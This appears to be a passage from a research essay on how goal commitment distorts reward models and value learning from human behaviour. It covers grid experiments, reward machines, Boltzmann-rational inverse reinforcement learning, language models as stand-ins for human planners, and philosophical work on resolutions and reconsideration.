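| Undecided | A step that reveals the west | Heading west | 0 |
| Undecided | A step that reveals the east | Heading east | 0 |
| Heading west | Reaches the western restaurant | Finished | 30 |
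| Heading west | Reaches the eastern restaurant | Finished | 30 − c |

This machine applies the penalty for changing goals at the restaurant door, so the discount shrinks the penalty and the value of the meal together. A planner that always takes the better option therefore persists after the engineered push whenever c is above 5.76, however far it still has to walk. Because the events in the table are visible on the map, a modeller who uses this machine can't decide after the fact that a player had no goal on an inconvenient trial, as someone defending a fixed penalty might in the dot game. However, the machine represents the player more crudely, because a person may choose a restaurant well before her steps reveal it. The machine's label also remains "heading west" until the meal, even if the planner crosses to the east.

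A reward machine has finite memory, so it can distinguish histories only if they fit different patterns from a finite list. These patterns are called regular expressions. A reward machine could not represent a penalty for abandoning a goal if the penalty grew without limit as more trials were spent on the goal, but it could represent one that stopped growing after ten trials.

Recent work extends the method without changing this limit. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) generalises ordinary machines, which give a fixed reward for each event, to allow for noisy rewards. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) uses a machine's state to separate problems in which an agent learns from the reward itself what to remember from those in which it doesn't. An agent that observes the machine's state along with its surroundings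 faces an ordinary Markov problem. But on the grid, the corresponding state is in the player's head, and the experimenter sees only where the figure goes.

### When any behaviour is optimal for something

The freedom to choose the state and reward makes these repairs possible, but it could also make them uninformative. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* gives a one-line proof that, for any set of actions chosen in each state, some reward makes exactly the policies that keep to those actions optimal. The reward is 0 for the chosen actions and −1 for all others. If the state includes the whole history of the trip, the chosen action can be whatever the player did next. The resulting planner reproduces the 35 players who persisted and the 15 who switched, but the same method could reproduce the reverse split equally well.

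Bowling and colleagues also show that if the reward for a step may depend on everything that came before, it can equal the change in the utility of the history. The reward hypothesis then holds trivially for anyone who satisfies the four standard axioms. They regard this version as unsatisfactory because an agent would need a complete memory to compute its reward. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes a shopper who buys ten apples and then two oranges. One utility function that explains her purchases assigns a utility of one to exactly that sequence, so it can't be used to predict what she would buy next week.

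An experiment on a grid therefore could not refute the claim that people maximise *some* reward, but it could refute a particular reward model. The goal-augmented planner with one fixed cost is such a model, and in its simplest form it does badly across the two games. It also makes predictions about experiments that Cheng and colleagues did not run. If 70 per cent persistence reflects a cost of 3.5 steps and the slope is 0.56, then 43 per cent of players should persist when doing so adds four steps, 20 per cent when it adds six, and 7 per cent when it adds eight.

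Some ways of adding flexibility also weaken a model more than others. Adding the current goal to the state is a modest change, because the same variable has to account for what players do after every kind of push. Adding a separate bonus for each crossroad weakens the model more, because the bonus at one crossroad doesn't predict what players will do at the next. The fairest alternative to the intention account would be a goal-augmented planner tested on new players and maps. Researchers would set its cost, slope and rule for choosing a goal using one set of players and maps, then test its predictions on another.

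### Models that contain a goal or an intention

Some formalisms represent a goal or an intention directly instead of deriving its influence from reward. Cohen and Levesque's logic specifies the conditions for dropping a goal, so the modeller need not choose a value for c. But its strictest form predicts that people won't change their minds even when the loss is large, and 15 of 50 players changed theirs for the sake of two steps. Cheng and colleagues mention two numerical alternatives. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues treat an intention as the best order in which to visit several rewarding places, which lets the agent plan for one place at a time. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues treat intention as a hidden mental state and predict people's moral judgements about runaway trolleys. Cheng and colleagues think neither model settles whether beliefs and desires alone would have been enough.

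A commitment such as "after turning west, never eat in the east" can be written in one line of temporal logic, a language for rules about the order of events. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recommend temporal logic and reward machines for preferences that extend over time. They point out that ordinary reward functions cannot easily express the desire to keep a promise unless someone carefully builds the promise into the state. They also criticise researchers for using "reward" to mean preferences, goals, intentions and values alike, although formal accounts of intentions as partial plans have existed since the 1980s.

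Abel and Ho compare such languages by what they can express and how easily a computer can work with them. Markov rewards express the least but suit dynamic programming, which solves the Bellman equation step by step. Temporal logic and reward machines also suit dynamic programming, and they add memory. Goals written as small programs that score behaviour can express even more, but some are harder to compute with than others. Rankings that give one aim absolute priority over another also express more than Markov rewards, but they do not suit dynamic programming. On this view, a numerical reward gets its meaning only from the preferences it represents, so two very different formulas can describe the same goal.

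*Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025) measures intention from outside, without changing the MDP. The thesis defines an "intention quotient" and a measure of agency for agents that act in an MDP, and uses them to judge afterwards whether an autonomous system that caused harm acted intentionally. The method compares what happened with what would have happened in similar circumstances. It assesses how intentional the behaviour was, but does not explain why a person would keep to a goal at a loss.

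| Formalism | What it remembers | Why it would persist at a loss | Late preference for the fixed-future path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position-only MDP | Nothing before the present cell | It would not | No |
| Goal-augmented MDP | The current goal | Changing the goal costs c | No |
| Reward machine | A finite summary of past events | The modeller attaches a penalty to switching | Only with a further reward |
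| Temporal logic | Whether past events satisfy a rule | A rule forbids the other restaurant | Only with a further rule |
| Cohen and Levesque's strictest commitment | The goal | Nothing has released it | No |
| Self-observation model | An intention inferred from earlier steps | The other restaurant no longer carries a reward | Yes |

Calling a variable "intention" instead of "current goal" adds no support for it. A modeller could adjust either until it fitted the choices it was meant to explain, so the evidence has to come from other measures as well. If players name a destination just before the push, that answer should predict where they go afterwards, how quickly they set off and which restaurant they can still locate from memory. If one variable predicted all of these, both the model with the goal in its state and the intention account would gain support. Separating the two would then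 require a case where they differ on what the variable does, such as the choice between two equally short paths.

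## What a value learner infers from a committed person

In the grid experiments, the instructions fixed the rewards by making the restaurants equally good and extra steps a loss. Cheng and colleagues could therefore treat any pattern in the players' choices that those rewards didn't predict as evidence of how people plan. A value learner, a system that infers what people want from their behaviour or judgements, instead assumes a way of planning and treats people's choices as evidence of their rewards. If its model of planning leaves out commitment, it will have to explain a committed person's persistence by changing the rewards it infers.

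### The choice rule in value learning

Inverse reinforcement learning uses the same Bayesian reasoning as inverse planning, but infers a reward function instead of choosing from a short list of goals. The learner often assumes the person is a Boltzmann planner.

Learning from human comparisons uses the same rule for a single choice. A person sees two options, such as two recorded trips or two answers from a chatbot, and picks the better one. The learner assumes that

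P(picks A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β[U(A) − U(B)]))

where U is the value the person places on each option. For a recorded trip, U is the total reward along the way. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers fit a reward function to many such choices, then train a language model to produce answers that score well on it.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe how researchers have extended the Boltzmann rule to rewards that people state outright, to whole policies and to things people say. The rule implies that adding a third option never changes the relative odds of choosing the first two. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' main objection is that the rule treats people's systematic errors as noise.

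Commitment provides a clear case of misspecification, a mismatch between the model of human choice that a learner assumes and how people actually choose. Under the Boltzmann rule, each slip is independent of the last, and slips towards one restaurant should be as common as slips towards the other that lose the same amount of reward. But a committed person's apparent errors all favour the goal she chose earlier.

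### A detour that looks like a preference

Suppose a woman has set off for restaurant A when a gust leaves her 11 steps from A and 9 from B. She goes to A anyway. A Boltzmann learner that ignores her earlier choice compares the hypothesis that she likes the restaurants equally with the hypothesis that A is worth four steps more to her than B. Let β be 1 per step, and let U be what a restaurant is worth to her, in steps, minus its distance.

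If she likes them equally, U(A) − U(B) is −2, and the chance that she goes to A is 1/(1 + e²), or 0.12. If A is worth four steps more, the difference is +2 and the chance is 0.88. Choosing A once favours a preference for A over equal liking by 7.4 to 1, and choosing it three times favours it by about 400 to 1. If she is like the players on the grid, who had no reason to prefer either restaurant, the learner is then almost certain that she prefers A when she does not.

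A learner that accounts for persistence draws a much weaker conclusion. If people who like both restaurants equally persist 70 per cent of the time, her choice has a probability of 0.70 given no preference. Its probability can't exceed 1 if she prefers A, so the evidence for a preference is at most about 1.4 to 1. The table shows the probability each learner would assign to her preferring A, starting from even odds.

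| Times she went to A at a two-step loss | Boltzmann learner | Learner that allows for persistence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | At most 59% |
| 3 | 99.8% | At most 74% |

The last figure applies if each person persists 70 per cent of the time. If instead 70 per cent of people always persist and the rest never do, three choices by the same woman are no more informative than one, and the limit stays at 59 per cent.

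The Boltzmann learner also counts one decision twice. Her first turn towards A, when the restaurants were equally far away, was fair evidence that she preferred it, at odds of about 2 to 1. When she returned to A after the gust, she may only have been carrying out the same decision. The learner treats the return as a new decision and raises the odds to more than 14 to 1.

Watching her on other days would help if she makes a new choice each time. If she has no preference, she will sometimes set off for B and persist with that. One such trip, with the distances reversed, counts against a four-step preference for A by about 48 to 1. The error is therefore most serious for goals that people choose once and pursue for a long time. A student who picks one of two equally attractive degrees may pass up easier alternatives many times, and the learner counts each refusal as new evidence that she preferred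 her subject all along.

A learner that also estimates β can make a different mistake. Suppose it observes only trips with such a gust, half of them begun towards each restaurant, and she persists on 70 per cent of them. She then goes to the farther restaurant more often than the nearer one, whichever restaurant is farther. With equal rewards, the best-fitting β is −0.42 per step, as if she enjoyed extra walking. If the learner does not allow negative values, it will set β to zero and infer that she ignores distance.

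Comparisons can mislead a learner in the same way. In the kitten stories, adults who chose whom to help before learning about the jobs kept to their choice in 72 per cent of stories, even though the other job was shorter. Existing preferences could explain at most 57 per cent, by the earlier estimate. A learner that recorded only the final answers would attribute the rest to extra concern for the chosen kittens. Someone who has called one chatbot answer better might also stick to that judgement in a later comparison, but the kitten stories do not test this.

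### Why an observer still finds the goal

The same model does well at inferring where a person is going. Cheng and colleagues gave the recorded trips to an observer that used inverse planning with an MDP, and calculated the probability it assigned after each step to the destination the player eventually reached. On maps with a crossroad after six steps, this probability was reliably higher for human trips than for the planner's trips from step 6 to step 11. In the online experiment, where the crossroad came after four steps, the gap lasted from step 4 to step 9.

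In both cases the gap first appeared at the crossroad, where people tended to take the fixed-future path. The observer would rarely expect that path from someone going to the other restaurant. The planner took the open-ended path about half the time, which left the observer in doubt for longer.

The MDP-based observer interprets people's behaviour better than that of an MDP planner because it has only two hypotheses, that the traveller wants A alone or B alone. A committed person behaves much like someone with a single goal. The planner in these experiments was rewarded at both restaurants, so neither hypothesis described it correctly.

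When the woman returns to A after the gust, the model can be used to infer her destination correctly but can mislead about her preferences. A step back towards A is efficient for someone who wants only A and a mistake for someone who wants only B, so the observer correctly concludes that she is going to A. A reward learner assumes that she is still choosing between the two restaurants, so it explains why she turned down the nearer one by attributing to her a preference she doesn't have.

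Cheng and colleagues compared two kinds of traveller but did not compare observers, so these results don't show that the observer is the best available. An observer that assumes a fixed goal should also be slow to recognise a change of mind, and 15 of the 50 players changed their minds after the engineered push. Cheng and colleagues advise caution in using MDPs to approximate human planning, especially when sources of reward conflict.

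### Which errors a Boltzmann learner can survive

Whether such errors matter depends on what the learned reward is for. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish learning a reward to imitate someone from learning it to find out their preferences. An engineer who wants a robot to imitate a skilled driver needs a reward that produces good driving, whether or not it describes what the driver wants, but someone trying to find out the driver's preferences needs a reward that describes them accurately.

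For the second purpose, they ask how far a person can depart from the assumed model before the learner goes wrong. They imagine a learner with unlimited data, which removes sampling error. It finds a reward that would produce the observed behaviour if the assumed model were true. They then compare that reward with the true one by two standards. The weaker standard is that both rewards make the same policies optimal, and the stricter one is that both rank all policies in the same order.

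For a Boltzmann learner, the weaker standard requires that the actions the person takes most often in each state be exactly the best ones. She must also sometimes take every action, but her choice probabilities can otherwise take any form. The stricter standard requires her to be a Boltzmann planner, and the learner can be wrong only about β.

Persistence violates the weaker condition if the learner keeps track of the person's goal. Of the people who were heading for A but were now two steps closer to B, 70 per cent went to A, so the most common choice was the worse one. After a forced pause, only 30 per cent went to A, and the better choice was again the most common. With β at 1, a learner would still infer after the pause that A is worth 1.2 steps more than B, but A is two steps farther away, so the learner would correctly recommend B from that position.

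A learner that records only a person's position would do better on the grid, because it would pool committed people who drifted into a cell with others who went there on purpose. Only 12 of the 450 trips on the first nine maps involved a player who kept heading for the original restaurant after random drift had made the other one closer. Nearly everyone else who was closer to one restaurant went to that one. Commitment distorts the learned reward only slightly if setbacks are rare and people choose each goal about equally often.

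The condition also requires the person to take equally good actions equally often. At the crossroad after four steps, 86 per cent of laboratory players took the fixed-future path, so the learner would wrongly conclude that this path was better. The mistake is harmless here, because an assistant that always took that path would arrive just as soon.

Skalse and Abate prove that a learner that assumes perfect choice lacks this protection and has no robustness to misspecification. It would infer from one trip to the farther restaurant that A was worth at least two extra steps. They also show that nearly all natural models of behaviour, including the Boltzmann model, lose their guarantee if the learner assumes the wrong discount. On the grid, two extra steps lower a restaurant's value much more with γ at 0.9 than with no discount, so a learner with the wrong discount would misjudge how much a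 persistent player had given up.

These theorems require exact agreement, so they leave open whether a small error in the model produces only a small error in the reward. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measured distances between rewards and found that very mild misspecification can lead to very large errors. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion, although it finds that Boltzmann learners recover rewards with little ambiguity when judged in the environment where they learned. Both results show that large errors are mathematically possible, but they don't measure how often human behaviour causes them. Restricting the possible rewards also helps in some cases. A learner that knows that only the restaurants carry rewards has fewer ways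 to go wrong than one that may attach a reward to any cell.

### Several rewards for the same behaviour

Even a correct model of choice leaves some of the reward undetermined. If a person is a Boltzmann planner, and we include β in Q to simplify the formula, then

log[P(a | s) / P(a′ | s)] = Q(s, a) − Q(s, a′)

Her choices therefore reveal differences between the values of actions, but not the values themselves. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces this result to work by economists and computer scientists in the 1990s and explains that recovering a unique reward requires further restrictions. A researcher who already knows the reward can use a person's choices to study something else, such as their beliefs. For example, if a server earns 1 for winning a game and 0 for losing it, the researcher can use the server's choices to study what they believe each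 serve will achieve. Cheng and colleagues similarly fixed the rewards to study planning.

In the restaurant example, suppose there is a switching cost c, like the one in the goal-augmented planner, and 70 per cent of people persist. With β at 1 per step,

value of A − value of B − 2 + c = ln(0.70/0.30) = 0.85

so the preference for A and the switching cost add up to 2.85 steps. The learner could attribute all 2.85 to the food at A, all of it to the cost of switching, or some to each. More observations of people persisting with A would make the total more precise without showing how to divide it.

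Comparisons have the same limitation. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) states that comparisons identify only differences in reward, and only for the kinds of options that people compared. It concludes that learning from human feedback can produce useful policies, but that the learned reward is not a measure of welfare without further assumptions. If every comparison came from people who had already chosen a goal, the data would provide little evidence of what those people wanted beforehand.

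*Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) analyses how another kind of error affects reward learning. The learner cannot see the full state of the world and has a slightly wrong model of how it changes. It therefore forms wrong beliefs about what happened on each recorded trip, which distort the reward it fits to people's comparisons. A person's current goal could be part of this hidden state. A learner with a wrong model of when people adopt and drop goals would then misidentify the person's goal and so misread why she made her choices.

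Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider a learner that makes no assumption about how people plan. They describe a person as a reward paired with a planner that turns the reward into behaviour. The learner observes only the behaviour. Any behaviour is compatible with any reward, because there is always a planner that would produce that behaviour regardless of the reward. Observing the person in more environments does not necessarily resolve this ambiguity.

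The usual remedy is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the pair, and show that this does not help. The woman's detour has at least four explanations, and an assistant would treat her very differently depending on which explanation's reward it maximised.

| How she plans | What she wants | What the assistant would do |
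|---|---|---|
| Tends to keep a goal once she has chosen it | Either restaurant, equally | Take her to the nearer one |
| Compares the restaurants afresh, with some noise | A, by about three steps | Take her to A if it is at most three steps farther |
| Takes whatever is most rewarding at once | To make exactly the moves she made | Repeat her moves |
| Always does what she wants least | The opposite of the third row | Make any moves except hers |

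The last two pairs need little more than a copy of her behaviour, so they are about as simple as an explanation can be. A sensible account of her biases has to add information, such as how strongly she persists and when. Replacing a planner and its reward with their opposites leaves the behaviour unchanged and the description about equally long. Simplicity therefore can't show whether she is pursuing her desires or thwarting them.

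The length of a description depends on the programming language, so the result holds only for languages that Armstrong and Mindermann consider reasonable. They also conjecture, but do not prove, that every sensible account is more complex than the degenerate ones. The practical conclusion does not depend on these details. A learner needs some assumption about what counts as a mistake, which Armstrong and Mindermann call a normative assumption, and it cannot get this from behaviour alone. Asking people what they want helps only if the learner also assumes that their answers are usually honest and well informed.

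Armstrong and Mindermann argue that people can judge one another's desires and mistakes because they share such assumptions. Those assumptions are not always stable. They cite a study in which people disagreed about the rational answer to a puzzle about risk, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other answer.

### Remedies and the knowledge they require

One remedy is to put known biases into the model of planning. As Armstrong and Mindermann recount, Evans and colleagues (2016) did this for short-sighted planning and hyperbolic discounting. Their method infers the person's biases and preferences together. A similar learner could include the woman's current goal and a penalty for switching away from it.

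The learner could then separate the switching cost from her preference for A by comparing trips in both directions. Suppose that, at a two-step loss, she persists with A on 90 per cent of trips and with B on 40 per cent. With β at 1, the A trips imply that the switching cost plus her preference is 4.2 steps, and the B trips imply that the switching cost minus her preference is 1.6. The switching cost is therefore 2.9 steps, and she prefers A by 1.3. This works only if the learner knows which goal she had and switching is equally hard in both directions.

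The method also fails if the list of biases is incomplete. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues warn that such a list reflects only what researchers currently know about human reasoning. Before 2021, it would not have included the persistence that Cheng and colleagues found on the grid. A learner that modelled hyperbolic discounting but not persistence would still have misinterpreted the detour, because nothing about the two restaurants would make a hyperbolic discounter reverse their ranking.

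A second remedy is to model the limits on a person's planning. Zhi-Xuan and another group of colleagues did this in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly Rational Planning Agents* (2020). Their observer assumes that a person plans part of the way, acts, and plans again when necessary. It can infer her goal even if her plan leads to a dead end and she has to turn back, but it needs a list of possible goals and a description of how she searches for a plan.

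This method suits committed people in one respect, because someone following a partial plan doesn't compare every option at every step. But it infers which goal a person is pursuing, not how much more she values that goal than the alternatives. It would correctly predict that the woman is going to A, but it would not show whether she likes A better.

Some researchers hope that resource rationality could explain many biases at once, so that a learner would not need a list of them. Armstrong and Mindermann agree that many biases might be the best use of limited thought in the environments where humans evolved. But they consider this extremely difficult to work out in practice, and they object that the approach treats human goals as roughly the same as what evolution selected for.

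A third remedy, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues credit to Shah and colleagues (2019), is to learn people's biases from data. Armstrong and Mindermann describe two ways to make this possible. The learner can start from a Boltzmann planner and adjust it to fit the behaviour, assuming people are close to Boltzmann planners. Or it can learn how people plan in tasks where the rewards are known and apply the result to other tasks.

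The grid is such a task, and a learner could use it to find out how strongly people persist, but the result would be hard to apply elsewhere. By the rough conversion in the previous section, the implied switching cost ranged from 0.5 to 5.3 steps across tasks, even though they all involved moving a figure around a small map. A learner trained on the engineered push would expect too much persistence in the dot game and so underestimate how much people preferred the dots they returned to.

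| Remedy | What the learner must know in advance | What it would still get wrong about commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Modelling known biases | The form of each bias | Effects of any bias missing from the list |
| Inferring goals from limited planners | The possible goals and how people search | How much a person prefers her goal |
| Adjusting a Boltzmann planner | That people are nearly Boltzmann planners | Large, consistent departures from that model |
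| Learning from tasks with known rewards | The rewards in those tasks | Persistence that varies between tasks |

*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) notes that several of these methods also assume the person's policy stays the same over time. It develops a method for inferring the rewards of someone who is still learning how to act. This could matter on the grid, where players might persist less once they noticed that persisting took extra steps. Commitment is a different kind of change, because a player can act differently in the same cell on two trips without having learned anything in between.

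### Using a language model in place of the planner

Large language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, so they might have picked up how people stick to goals without anyone writing a formula for it. A value learner could then use a language model, instead of an MDP, to estimate what a person with given desires would do. This would work only if language models persist with goals and give them up as people do.

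*Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) compared people with five models. In the main experiment, players of an alchemy game chose which of six potions to try to make. The 175 human participants usually explored several potions and practised the recipes they had found. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3 32B chose the same potion as on the previous trial more than 90 per cent of the time, compared with 54 per cent for people.

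They also converted the fishing game into text, had each model play it 40 times, and measured persistence bias as the original study did, by calculating the saving at which a player is equally likely to stay or switch.

| Player | Average persistence bias, in trials | Nets filled | Picked the best alternative after leaving a worse goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 3.17 | 38.6 | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.49 | 39.0 | 97% |
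| Qwen3 32B | 2.67 | 34.1 | 90% |
| GPT-5 | 4.55 | 36.7 | 94% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Too few switches to estimate | Fewer than people | Too few switches to estimate |
| Centaur | −1.68 | 20.1 | 82% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 abandoned its first goal in only 10 of the 40 games, and only once in each. Centaur had the opposite bias and gave up its goal too soon. This is surprising because its developers trained it on data from psychology experiments to predict human choices. Part of the problem may have been technical, since Centaur often gave an answer that was not among the options and had to try again.

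A value learner would draw different conclusions depending on which of these models it used. Suppose a player keeps collecting octopus although switching to crab would save three trials. People do this about half the time, so it is weak evidence that she prefers octopus. A learner that used Centaur to predict people's choices would assign hers a low probability and infer a strong preference for octopus. One that used Claude Sonnet 4.5 would infer almost nothing from it.

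An average bias close to that of people is not enough to show that a model commits to goals as people do. Qwen3 32B had such a bias, but it filled fewer nets and chose worse alternatives when it switched. Molinaro and colleagues attribute its score to generally poor play rather than human-like commitment. Gemini 2.5 Pro was close to people on all three measures, but the human data were public, so the model may have seen them in training.

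Gemini's scores also varied less than people's, with a standard deviation of 0.53 trials compared with 1.63. Molinaro and colleagues' statistical test did not show a reliable difference between the two distributions, but a learner that relied on Gemini would predict that nearly everyone is about equally persistent. It would then wrongly attribute an unusually stubborn player's persistence to an unusually strong preference.

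Telling a model to act as a student in a psychology study did little to make its choices in the potion game more human. Molinaro and colleagues acknowledge that newer models may behave differently. *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025) found a related difference in conversation, where someone describing a bad result may want to be both informative and kind. People told to be informative gave that aim more weight than people told to be kind did, but still balanced the two. Language models given one of these goals shifted in the same direction, but further than people did.

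Neither study used a language model to infer anyone's rewards. Molinaro and colleagues had the models play whole games, so each choice followed from the model's own earlier choices. A closer test would give a model the record of a real player's game up to some point and ask how likely each next choice would be if the player valued the three creatures in a particular way. A value learner could then use those probabilities to estimate what each creature was worth to that player. The correct answer is known, because every full net earned 25 pence whatever it contained. If the language model's probabilities accounted for commitment, the learner should find that octopus, crab and fish were equally valuable, even for the most stubborn players.

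## Whether a commitment is part of what a person wants

A learner could predict exactly when a person will keep to a goal and when she will drop it, and still be unable to determine how to help her. Her persistence could be a mistake to correct or a decision to carry out. Both descriptions fit the same behaviour, so watching her for longer would not show which is right.

Suppose a woman has one free day a week for the coming year. She could restore an old sailing dinghy or write a history of her street, but not both. She finds them equally attractive and chooses the boat. A week later, before she has bought anything or done any work, the city archive puts its records online, which would make the history easier to write and more complete. An assistant program plans her free days and orders what she needs. It estimates how much she would get out of each project, and it scored both at 100 points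 when she chose but now scores the history at 104. It also correctly predicts that she will stay with the boat unless the history is more than 10 points better. The assistant can order varnish, plan a day with the records, or tell her the news and wait.

### Commitment as a mistake

On the simplest view, her attachment to the boat is noise in the evidence about what she wants. The argument has four premises.

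1. How good the year is for her depends only on what she gets out of the project.
2. Choosing the boat did not change what she would get out of either project.
3. The archive has made the history slightly better.
4. The assistant should do what is better for her.

If all four are true, the assistant should plan for the history and allow for her attachment as it would allow for a typing error.

Sun's *The Normative Power of Resolutions* quotes a worry from the philosopher John Broome that supports the second premise: "How could you create a reason for yourself out of nothing?" If deciding on something gave a person a reason to do it, she could make a pointless act reasonable just by deciding on it, which philosophers call bootstrapping.

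The first premise is easier to doubt, because she may also want to be someone who finishes what she starts. In *How Is Strength of Will Possible?*, the philosopher Richard Holton (a different Holton from the one who led the fishing study) considers whether such a desire could explain strength of will, but objects that it would have to be so strong that it approached a fetish. He also thinks that keeping a resolution feels like an effort, not like one desire defeating another, and concludes that people have a separate faculty of willpower. A review of his book *Willing, Wanting, Waiting* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews questions what it means to distinguish willpower from other mental effort, and what evidence could show the difference.

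The assistant could account for a desire to finish things without a theory of willpower. If keeping to her decision is worth 5 points to her, the boat scores 105 and the alternative scores 104. But the assistant should add those points only if she cares about keeping to her decisions, and her persistence alone doesn't show that she does.

The grid experiments have the same limitation. They show that players were biased towards the first restaurant, but not that anyone approved of this bias. Players persisted less after a forced pause, which is slight evidence that many would not have stood by the choice. The kitten stories come closer to testing for approval, because participants knew that the other job was shorter when they declined to switch. Even so, they were choosing whom to help, and nobody asked them whether a person *should* stick to such a choice.

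Researchers could test this directly by offering players an autopilot that takes them to the nearer restaurant after every drift. Players who accepted it would be treating their persistence as a mistake. Some might refuse only because they like to steer, so the researchers would also need to offer an autopilot that always continues to the first restaurant. Players who chose that one, knowing the distances, would be endorsing the bias.

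### Reasons not to look again

A second view is that commitment is a good policy for someone with limited time and uneven judgement.

1. Reopening a settled question takes time, and people sometimes do it when their judgement is poor.
2. A person who usually leaves settled questions closed therefore achieves more of her own aims than one who keeps reopening them.
3. If a habit is worth having for this reason, it is reasonable to follow it even on an occasion when looking again would have changed her mind.

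The assistant should then respect her choice of the boat for as long as the habit serves her.

Most of the dispute is about the third premise. Richard Holton's *Strength of Will* (2009), a lecture handout, defends it with the example of a ship under attack. The instruments place the attacker somewhere within an arc of 30 degrees. The defender could wait and calculate the exact position, but he expects more attacks and needs to attend to them, so he plans to fire a barrage across the whole arc. If he reconsidered when the time came to fire, he would find the exact position and fire a single missile. He is still right not to reconsider, because using more missiles saves him time. It would be irrational to reconsider, conclude that one missile was better, and then fire the barrage anyway.

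Holton is mainly interested in resolutions, which are intentions that people form partly to defeat desires they expect to have later. He says that someone who drops one restaurant for another because of a new desire is at worst fickle, while someone who drops a resolution may be weak-willed. Nothing on the grid tempted the players, so this defence of resolutions does not cover them. It covers the woman only if she chose the boat partly to stop herself from drifting towards other projects. Even then, the archive is a new fact, not a passing mood. Sun suggests as a rule of thumb that people should not reconsider a resolution because of the thing it was meant to guard against. Someone who has resolved to watch one episode of a series should not reconsider because it ended on a cliffhanger, but may reconsider if she learns that she was wrong about a deadline.

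Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle is an extreme case of the distinction between reconsidering and revising. A sponsor will pay you a fortune if you intend tonight to drink something tomorrow that will make you ill for a day. You receive the money before the time to drink, so by then you have nothing to gain from drinking. If you can foresee this, it is hard to see how you could form the intention. Richard Holton thinks that a person who reconsiders after receiving the money should change her mind, but that it is less clear whether she should reconsider. If such offers were common, parents would be sensible to teach their children not to reconsider. He finds the same pattern in ordinary favours. If you help me first, I do something wrong just by asking myself whether to help you in return.

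He adds that a person can leave a question closed only if she doesn't reflect on whether to do so, because once she is deciding whether to reconsider, she is already reconsidering. This makes the policy awkward for an assistant. The woman can keep to the boat by not thinking about the history, but the assistant has already compared the two and can only decide what to do with the result.

An assistant's ability to recalculate with almost no effort may also remove one of the reasons for the policy. In *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents*, Cariani discusses a design in which a program ignores options that conflict with its plans, unless a quick check marks one as worth another look. The check is only useful if it takes less effort than full deliberation. If full deliberation takes almost none, a separate check may be redundant, because the program can compare all its options all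 the time.

Cariani replies that deliberation rarely takes so little effort in open-ended tasks, such as finishing a script or choosing what to talk about. Spending a year on a boat is such a task. The assistant's 104 is a guess about how a person will feel about work she has not yet done, and more computing power would not make it much more reliable. Cariani proposes that an agent should reconsider when a rival option is sufficiently valuable in some respect that takes almost no effort to assess. A publisher's offer for the finished history might be enough, but a few hours saved at the archive probably would not. Passing this check only makes the history an option again, and someone still has to choose it.

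Critics doubt that resolutions work at all. In his later account, Richard Holton treats a resolution as two intentions, one to do something and another not to let the first be deflected. Liberman, in *Reconsidering Resolutions*, objects that whatever tempts a person to drop the first intention will also tempt her to drop the second. Liberman would replace the second intention with a desire not to reconsider, strengthened by the desire to be an effective agent. Bruxvoort (2023), in *Resolution and Resolve*, answers that temptation can overwhelm this desire too. Effective people also don't keep every resolution. An athlete who follows her training plan too rigidly is likely to injure herself or burn out. Bruxvoort concludes that the most rational way to resist temptation is to develop a character that does not feel it.

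Only part of this criticism applies to an assistant. Bruxvoort quotes Bratman's example of Ann, who prefers one beer and a book to an evening of several beers, but each night, after the first beer, briefly prefers a second. Liberman objects that Ann's resolve will weaken along with her preference. An assistant that Ann has asked to stop her at one beer does not share her desire for a second, so it can keep to her earlier preference. But the point about rigidity applies more strongly to the assistant, since it will not notice by itself a reason to make an exception, such as her birthday.

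### Whether deciding creates a reason

Sun objects to the policy view on different grounds. Sartre describes a gambler who resolves to stop and, at the table the next day, finds that his resolution no longer restrains him. If resolutions matter only because a habit of keeping them is beneficial, it is hard to say what he does wrong by gambling that day, because he can lapse once without losing the benefits of the habit. Sun therefore argues that resolutions give reasons as promises do.

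1. A promise gives the person who makes it a reason to keep it on each particular occasion.
2. Whatever gives promises this force is also present in resolutions.
3. So resolving to do something gives a person a reason to do it, in addition to her reasons for resolving.

The argument is a problem for value learning because of a further premise, that her new reason comes from having decided on the boat and not from anything the boat will bring her. A reward that depends only on what she gets out of the project leaves this reason out.

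Sun uses two theories of promising to defend the second premise. According to Thomas Scanlon, promises matter because they give other people assurance about what will happen. A woman who resolves to restore a boat gives herself similar assurance, and may plan her year around it. According to David Owens, a promise gives someone else authority over what the promiser does. Sun thinks resolutions likewise secure a person's authority over herself.

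The analogy between resolutions and promises is weakest on release. Someone who has received a promise can release the person who made it. Someone who makes a resolution is both parties, so she can release herself whenever she likes, and a reason she can cancel at will seems a poor defence against temptation. Sun could reply that she has the reason until she cancels it, and that forgetting a resolution or drifting away from it does not cancel it.

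Sun also uses the analogy with promises to argue against bootstrapping. A donkey that has resolved to eat the right-hand bale of hay has no reason to keep walking towards it once the wind has blown the bale away, just as a promise to meet someone at the airport lapses if the flight is cancelled. The gusts on the grid left both restaurants available and only made one slightly farther away, and a promise to meet a friend does not lapse because the drive gets a little longer. On Sun's account, then, the players who turned back had some reason to do so, though it may have been too weak to justify two extra steps.

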